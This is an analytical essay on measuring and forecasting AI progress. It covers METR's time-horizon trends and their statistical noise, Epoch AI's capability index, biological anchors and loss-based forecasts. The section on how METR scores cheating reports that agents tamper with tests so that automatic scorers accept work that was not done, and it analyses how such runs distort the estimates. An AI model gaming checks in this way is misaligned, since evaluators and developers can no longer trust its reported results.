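The larger suite was also soon nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It introduced a new set of tasks called TH2 and reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It also presented a separate statistical model called MCI.

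Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended tasks, on which models do worse. The longer tasks partly restore the suite's ability to measure the most capable models. But the longer a task is, the harder it is to check its estimated length against real human attempts.

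### How the doubling time depends on the years fitted

METR has published several doubling times, and much of the difference between them comes from which models the fit includes. The table also shows the yearly growth each one implies. The figure for models since 2023 comes from Metavert and includes the March correction, while METR calculated the other Time Horizon 1.1 figures before that correction.

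| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Original | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9-fold |
| Original | 2024 to late 2025 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

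The main result of METR's original paper was a doubling time of about seven months. Fitting only the models released since 2023 gives about four months. News reports sometimes confuse the two figures. Newsroom America, for example, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot.

Forecasts depend heavily on which years are used to estimate the doubling time. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. If horizons double every 196 days from February 2026, a model would reach 167 hours in about February 2028. With a doubling time of 129 days, the date would be about June 2027, and with 89 days, about January 2027.

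A long window includes more models, so any one of them affects the trend less, but it averages over periods in which developers built models in very different ways. If the pace has changed, a short window describes recent progress better, but it includes very few models. Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, and expressed low confidence in the trend through them alone. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, likewise notes that the first hints of a speed-up were based on very few data points.

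Later measurements have strengthened the case that progress sped up. In the original data, o3 was already above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.006$). Adding 2025 models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 143 to 109 days on the original suite, and the November report gives a similar figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The size of the speed-up is less certain, because changing the tasks in January shortened the estimate from 109 days to 89.

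### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The most common criticism of the time horizon is that it is based on very few tasks at the lengths that matter most. The AI researcher Shashwat Goel counted 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the original suite, the range where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. The full suite had 170 tasks, though The Decoder reported that the test "only covers 14 samples".

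With so few tasks, chance can change the estimated horizon substantially. If the horizon depended only on those 14 tasks and the model solved half of them, the standard error of the success rate would be about 13 percentage points. If log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length, an error of that size changes the horizon by a factor of about 1.9. The actual fit also uses the shorter and longer tasks, which improves the estimate only to the extent that the assumed shape of the curve is right.

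METR's author accepts much of this criticism. According to the note, METR chose a few good tasks over many poor ones and did the least work that would establish the main result, because writing tasks and timing people are both very expensive. The dataset was large enough at first, but its shortage of tasks longer than two hours eventually became a problem. The author still defends the long-run trend because its horizons span several orders of magnitude. If one model's horizon is off by a factor of two, the error is one doubling in a trend that covers almost twelve doublings from GPT-2 to o3.

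The published intervals are also wide. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) quotes an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is 12 times the bottom, which is 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days.

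Both intervals extend much further upward than downward. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually solves. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the suite, few tasks remain to show where its success rate would drop below 50%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

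METR's staff have responded by telling people not to rely on such figures. David Rein, also quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The note for METR adds that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the errors are shared. Even so, according to the note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

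METR also leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows the same rule when it fits separate trends from 2019 and from 2023. The rule keeps the least reliable measurements out of the fit, but it can bias the result. Suppose two new models both have true horizons of 14 hours, but because of noise METR measures one at 10 hours and the other at 20. The rule excludes only the second, which lowers the recent end of the trend line and makes growth look slower than it is.

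Longer tasks would solve the problem, but timing people on them is expensive. The hardest tasks in the suite that Lee described took people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. At that rate, timing three successful attempts at a 160-hour task would take about six attempts in total and cost nearly $50,000. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

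### How reliable the human times are

The horizon can only be as accurate as the human completion times used to calculate it, which depend partly on whom METR hires. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict, and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A one-hour horizon therefore means an hour of work for a capable newcomer, which might be a few minutes for someone who knows the project.

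METR also chose to combine the times with a geometric mean. An ordinary average would make its task-length estimates about 25% longer. METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but five hours of work without success is some evidence that a task takes more than five hours. According to the note, METR's choices were reasonable and consistency mattered most.

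Consistency protects the doubling time because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the slope. If every human time is too short by a factor $k$, every true horizon is $kh$, and

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h.$$

The whole line moves up by $\log_2 k$ and keeps its slope. Even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect over the full range. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If the recorded times were right for the shortest tasks but only half the true value for the longest, the real range would be 14.3 doublings, and the estimated doubling time would be about 7% too long.

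A reanalysis by a LessWrong user supports this argument. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treated each task's human time as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. They would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other. AI wrote almost all of the code, so an independent replication would be useful, and the code is public.

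Recent changes in the trend are harder to defend in this way because they rest on a narrow range of long tasks. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that the times for most of the longer tasks are estimates not based on human attempts, so a consistent error in them could distort how much progress appeared to speed up in 2025. On the original suite, horizons rose from 110 minutes for o3 to 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, an increase of 1.4 doublings. If the task times used for Opus 4.5's horizon were 1.5 times too long and those used for o3's were right, the real increase would be only 0.8 doublings, and METR would have overstated the growth rate by about 70%.

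METR's chart could also understate how fast recent models' horizons have grown. This would happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than a typical professional would need. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR did this.

### How METR scores cheating

An automatic scorer can accept a run in which the agent didn't do the work, for example because it tampered with the test. Metavert reports that at least 16% of the scored successes on tasks over eight hours were illegitimate. These tasks determine the horizons of the best models, so the choice of how to count such runs can matter more than all the others.

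METR's June 2026 estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A simplified example shows how the range can become so wide. Suppose an agent solves 40% of 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on another 30% and fails the rest. Suppose also that its log-odds of success fall by 0.4 with each doubling of task length, however cheating is scored. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is then about 8 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 70 hours if it counts as success.

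| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 26 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | 70 hours |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, but it may be more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve.

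METR said that its June figures were not robust. Better scoring would reduce the problem, but according to the note for METR it is hard to achieve because developers can train models on any automatically scored task by rewarding success. Tasks that don't overstate real ability at all therefore have to be more realistic than the ones developers train on.

The scoring rule affects forecasts most if newer models cheat more often than older ones, because the rule then changes the slope of the trend as well as the latest point. The range from 11 to 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 20 months of progress at one doubling every 129 days.

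## Joining many benchmarks on one capability scale

METR has to time people doing a task before it knows how hard the task is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead infers the difficulty of each test from the scores of AI models, which takes almost no extra work because the scores already exist. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single equation to all the scores. The ECI applies the same method to newer data.

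### One equation for every score

The method gives each AI model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The log-odds are linear, as in METR's curve, and equal $\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)$. METR uses the logarithm of the model's horizon as its capability and the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty.

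The equation can place a model on the scale even if it never took one of the tests. Suppose three invented models have these scores, with log-odds in brackets:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% (1) | 1.8% (−4) |
| Q | 88% (2) | 12% (−2) |
| R | not taken | 73% (1) |

Let test A have a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A model's log-odds on A then equal its capability, so P is at 1 and Q is at 2. Q is one unit above P, and its log-odds on test B are 2 higher than P's, so B has a slope of 2. Q's log-odds of −2 on B put it one unit below B's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. R's log-odds of 1 on B put it half a unit above that difficulty, at 3.5. The equation predicts that R would score 97% on test A.

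This works because P and Q have scores on both benchmarks. If only one model did, many combinations of slope and difficulty would fit B equally well. The researchers therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Scores near zero can cause large errors. If P had scored 3% on test B instead of 1.8%, B's slope would be about 1.5 and R's capability would be about 4.0, half a unit higher. The real fit is less sensitive to any one score because it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. But the newest benchmarks have few high scores, and the researchers think the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

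A single number per model is a simplification, but it predicts most scores fairly well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A scale built mostly from coding tests would therefore rank these developers differently from one built mostly from image tests.

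The result also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks, because the method counts each benchmark's average score as one data point per model, however many questions the benchmark has. Splitting a benchmark into two equally hard halves and publishing both scores would double its influence.

### What the numbers mean

The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving every slope, would leave all predicted scores unchanged. The researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A one-unit gain in capability therefore multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by $e$, or about 2.7. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, it multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

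The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the WinoGrande scale these models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale equals roughly 24 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data. As with degrees Celsius, ratios of ECI values are not meaningful, so these scores do not imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

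Scores on individual benchmarks make an ECI value easier to interpret. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini on its medium setting has an ECI of about 142. It answered 78% of the questions correctly on a mock school mathematics contest but only 19% on FrontierMath.

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. Shuffling the dates would not change the estimated capabilities, so any steady trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption. The researchers add dates and compute afterwards to measure the trend and estimate algorithmic efficiency.

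*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the capability of record-setting models released since 2023 rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. The researchers repeated the fit 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks and got a median of 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

They also checked whether developers' efforts to do well on popular tests had inflated the scale. They compared recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had published its own results with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

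Extending the trend gives a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, three years after the researchers made the forecast. The expected gain of 1.65 units is about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make this more concrete, the researchers compared capabilities with METR's time horizons for the models that had both, and fitted

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

with $h$ in minutes. The relationship had an $R^2$ of 0.85. At 0.55 units a year, it implies that horizons double about every four months.

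The published forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 17 such weeks at a capability of 4.5. At 4.4 it gives about 1,900 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The capability forecast is much more reliable than its conversion into task length, because a capability increase of 0.1 lengthens the horizon by almost half and the formula comes from models whose horizons were at most a few hours.

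### Evidence that progress sped up in 2024

The researchers tested whether the rate of progress had changed by fitting two connected straight lines to the frontier, with the breakpoint estimated from the data. The best fit had a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

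That test often raises false alarms. When the researchers ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for closer study.

Epoch AI has since repeated the comparison with ECI data:

| Analysis | Earlier rate per year | Later rate per year | Dividing point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.352 units | 0.689 units | April 2024 |
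| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | about 8 points | about 15 points | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data as of September 2026 | 6 points (non-reasoning models) | 14 points (reasoning models) | type of model |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the most thorough test. It compares eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI added models to the data one at a time and, at each step, tested how well each curve predicted the next six months of releases. This guards against choosing a curve that fits past data only because it is flexible.

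Epoch AI applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on all of these except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish its exact form.

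Progress on WeirdML followed a single straight line. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers' recent training has not targeted these conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for a change in pace could easily have missed one. The measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically scored tasks. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

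Reasoning models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimated break in April 2024 came five months before the first of them. Epoch AI's figures for non-reasoning models also show a change at about the time of the break. The best score among these models rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It rose 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5, so the average of 6 points a year covers one year with almost no progress and one with rapid progress.

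The flat year depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. In Epoch AI's September figures, GPT-4 scores 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, now lists it at 122. The revision may come from a new statistical model for the index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 4, 2026. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still at 130, the revision would roughly double the rate of progress between the two models, from 3 to 6 points a year, and make the later speed-up smaller.

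As of September 2026, the ECI frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI extends this trend to a score of 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next model to set a record. Globaia reports a current best of 174, but that score is a poor check on the forecast because the statistical model has changed.

### A scale without a natural unit

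Critics of such scales object that capability has no natural unit. We can lay two one-metre lengths side by side to check that they are equal, but we have no similar way to check that the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI is as large as the step from 150 to 160. If the steps are not equal, a steady rise in points doesn't show steady progress.

For example, suppose we stretch the ECI so that each point below 136 becomes 2.3 points. All models keep their ranks. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models lies below 136, so its slope rises from 6 points a year to about 14. The line for reasoning models lies above 136, so its slope stays at 14 and the two rates now match. If we also adjust each benchmark's curve to fit the new scale, it predicts exactly the same scores as the old one.

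Steady growth is no more secure. Suppose the frontier goes from 137 to 151 to 165 in three successive Septembers, roughly as on Epoch AI's line for reasoning models. The table shows the same progress on three scales that rank all models above 130 identically:

| Scale | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 137 | 151 | 165 | 14, then 14 |
| $2^{(\text{ECI}-137)/10}$ | 1.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 1.6, then 4.3 |
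| $\log_2(\text{ECI}-130)$ | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 1.6, then 0.7 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third. The choice of scale also affects forecasts. Repeating the latest yearly gain on each scale and converting the result back to the ECI gives 179, 172 and 188 for September 2027.

Redrawing the scale in this way does not change claims that depend only on the order of models and their release dates. For example, Epoch AI's September figures give Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, a score of 157. The frontier first passed that level in March, so Kimi K3 was about four months behind on any such scale. Given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could be roughly three to seven months.

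| Claim | Holds on every scale that keeps the order? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-5 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 was about four months behind the frontier | Yes |
| A given model would score 80% on a given benchmark | Yes, if the benchmark's curve changes with the scale |
| The frontier has risen faster since April 2024 | No |
| GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 | No |
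| The frontier rises by the same amount each year | No |

With the older data included, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet the earlier step impressed many users more. They may have noticed the later progress less because developers released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But they may also have been judging on a different scale, and we can't tell from the scores which scale is right.

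The data allow less freedom in choosing the scale than these examples suggest. The equation assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Benchmarks of different difficulty overlap, so stretching one part of the scale would make some curves lopsided and leave others unchanged. If the assumption is right, we can only shift the scale or multiply it by a constant, so the ratio between two rates of progress is meaningful.

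The evidence for the S-curve is limited. The researchers also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. The two shapes can give different distances between models. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each one unit. On a straight line, the last step is less than a third as long as the first. With many overlapping benchmarks, most models score in the middle range of some test, where the shapes differ least, so a different curve would probably change the distances between individual models more than the overall rise.

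The mix of tests could distort the scale more seriously. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which are especially good at such problems. If these benchmarks make up most of the upper part of the scale, it measures a different mix of skills there than lower down, and reasoning models would appear to progress faster partly because the upper part favours their strengths. The researchers' random subsets of benchmarks don't rule this out, since each would contain much the same mix. WeirdML's straight line fits this explanation, but it also fits Epoch AI's account of developers' training priorities.

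Benchmark scores can't show whether the shift is appropriate, because that is a judgement about which skills are valuable. It may be appropriate if reasoning matters more in the difficult work people want AI to do.

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by converting their forecasts back into benchmark scores. An ECI forecast implies a score on each test, which they can check against later models' results. They could also compare scales built in different ways by extending each from the same early data and checking which best predicted later benchmark scores. Epoch AI's test of eight curves measured errors in points on each index, so its results can help forecasters choose a curve for a given scale but not choose between scales.

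### How task length compares

The time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, a unit that has meaning outside the statistical model. Two hours of work are twice as long as one, however the scale is drawn. The finding that METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to about four is therefore a claim about hours of human work, and it doesn't depend on how one defines capability. Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, with a break in October 2024, and a 90% acceleration in the ECI, with a break in April.

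The same problem arises when we treat hours as a measure of capability. METR's estimates rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. That step was larger in hours than all earlier progress in AI combined, a conclusion few people would accept. It was only a little more than one doubling, and on the ECI it was a gain of 5 points, from 150 to 155, compared with about 24 points between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

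The ECI and the time horizon are largely consistent for this step. Five ECI points are about 0.21 units on the WinoGrande scale. Under the formula for converting capability into task length, that corresponds to a 2.2-fold increase in the horizon, close to the measured increase of about 2.4-fold. The ECI's straight line and METR's exponential curve are roughly the same trend on different axes, so it makes little sense to cite one as evidence of gradual progress and the other of explosive progress.

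The exponential growth in hours may partly reflect how the time people need increases with difficulty. A somewhat harder problem often takes a person several times as long, and a beginner may need weeks for something an expert does in an afternoon. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need, steady improvement in AI will produce exponential growth in the time horizon. Plotting doublings instead of hours removes this effect, but only if the multiplier is the same for short and long tasks.

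METR's shortest tasks are also single steps, while success on a long task usually requires getting many steps right. If a task has 20 independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 12% to 36%. The same improvement in per-step reliability can therefore look much larger once models reach the longer tasks. Models reached those tasks at about the same time as the ECI's mix of tests changed, so the agreement between the two accelerations is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measurements were fully independent.

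## The case for projecting compute and algorithmic progress

Unlike capability scales, compute has a natural unit. A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP performs ten times as many operations as one of $10^{25}$ FLOP, regardless of which tests a forecaster prefers. Dollars and megawatts are just as easy to compare.

Forecasters who start from inputs also believe they are working with the causes of progress, because models improve when developers use more compute, more data and better methods, not simply as time passes. In a 2022 guide to one such forecast, Epoch AI points out that many of the algorithms behind deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute. By its count, compute had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010, while efficiency at recognising images had grown 44-fold since 2012.

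Changes in compute are also easier to anticipate than changes in test scores, because companies commit to chips, power and buildings years ahead. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists analyses of the largest data centers' capacity through 2028 and the leading developers' growth through 2027. Sarma and colleagues distrust precise dates for advanced AI, but they still think these trends are informative because they reflect the economics of hardware and the decisions of investors with money at stake.

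Scaling laws connect compute and algorithmic progress to results, and researchers have found that these laws hold over many orders of magnitude of compute. Projecting these inputs can also give forecasters some information about abilities that no current test measures.

### Abilities without a trend

A performance trend can't begin until some system scores above zero. Erdil illustrates the problem with a table of what AI systems could do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among the abilities people cared about most by 2025.

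Erdil finds the same mistake in economics, where forecasters assumed that AI would only get better at the kinds of task it already did. In an influential 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Later in the decade, when most successful systems made predictions from labelled examples, some economists expected future AI to be a cheaper source of predictions.

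Erdil would instead ask what resources a task requires, using the human brain as proof that the amount it uses is enough. He estimates that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. A person reaches the age of 30 in about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations. Developers already have that much compute, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be fairly compact because the human genome holds less than 100 megabytes of relevant information.

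Erdil estimates when developers might find such an algorithm by treating evolution as a search that used at most $10^{45}$ FLOP, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. He guesses that AI developers had spent between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ FLOP in total by early 2025, and that this total would grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at any order of magnitude up to $10^{45}$, covering three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders gives a 16% to 20% chance of success. Erdil halves the upper figure to allow for errors in the model and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He considers this too low, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

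Almost all of that result comes from the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely. Ng's table is better evidence, but mainly against lists of tasks. A projection of compute made in 2016 would have suggested that AI would gain new abilities, but it would not have shown that programming would be one of them. Erdil does offer a rule for the order in which abilities arrive. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has given people no special advantage, so he puts scientific reasoning ahead of physical skills.

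### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to build a probabilistic model of when powerful AI might appear, in a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy (AXRP, 2021). She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. She used six comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

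| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from feedback within 1 to 1,000 seconds | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within $10^3$ to $10^6$ seconds | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
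| Long horizon | Feedback within $10^6$ to $10^9$ seconds | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The horizons in the table describe how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, which is different from METR's time horizon. A model that needs a million examples needs a million seconds of experience if each example takes a second to judge, and 86,400 times as much if each takes a day. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

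She then projected when developers could pay for that much compute. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The median date was 2052, with about an 8% chance of a date before 2030.

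In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She did so because she now thought that AI would need to do less to be transformative and that training with short horizons might be enough, and because the field had moved faster than she expected.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error in Cotra's original forecast to its estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency would grow. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. Their figures for spending and chip prices were close. They assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, but according to the data it tripled each year.

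Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the required compute halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability, and she warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image recognition study had used an easy one.

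Errors in a growth rate compound, so they can shift a forecast by years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, so a model needing $10^{35}$ FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude away. Closing that gap takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives a date of 2042. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes less than 12 years, which gives about 2032. Astral Codex Ten reports that recalculating Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures gives 2030.

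That recalculation shows how much one input matters, but it doesn't confirm the anchors. Grok 4's training compute of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, multiplied by five years of threefold annual efficiency gains, is equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, yet Grok 4 did not cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. But Cotra gave that anchor little weight, and no training run has come near the medians of the others.

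In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms of the method and defends it as a way to set rough limits on the date. Those limits depend on representing the uncertainty in each input honestly. In a critique quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values. With a wide range for efficiency growth, the forecast would have assigned early dates a much higher probability.

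### From loss to human-like text

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a replacement for the anchors that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They complained that biological anchors predict only when human-level AI will arrive and nothing along the way, so nobody can backtest them. Their own method starts from a scaling law for a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word):

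$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens it is trained on. $E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this law in 2022 and estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34 and $\beta$ at about 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18%.

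Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget $C$ has to trade model size against data. The lowest loss comes from increasing both together. With 100 times as much compute, the model should be about 8 times as large and learn from about 12.5 times as many tokens. On that path the avoidable loss follows a power law in compute alone:

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.15}$$

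Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. Other researchers have found similar power laws for images, other kinds of data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Barnett and Besiroglu turn loss into a milestone by asking how much text a judge must read to tell a model's writing from an expert's. On average, each token shifts an ideal judge's log-odds by $L - E$. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure has to reach odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.2. Since the judge goes the wrong way one time in ten, the average shift is $0.8 \times 2.2 = 1.76$. If human judges need $s$ times as much text as an ideal one, the number of tokens they read is

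$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

Epoch AI later used a median of 53 for $s$. If a model's avoidable loss is 0.2, a human judge would then need about 470 tokens, or a few paragraphs, to tell its text from a human's. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, 12 times as many, so a model that could pass for a scientist over a whole paper would need an avoidable loss 12 times smaller. With an exponent of 0.15, that reduction would take roughly ten million times as much compute.

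Because the exponent is small, requiring a text four times as long multiplies the compute by about 8,000. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for $s$, which came from a poll of its staff, were 9.8 and 290. The required compute differs by more than nine orders of magnitude between these two values. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed experiments with human judges to narrow this range.

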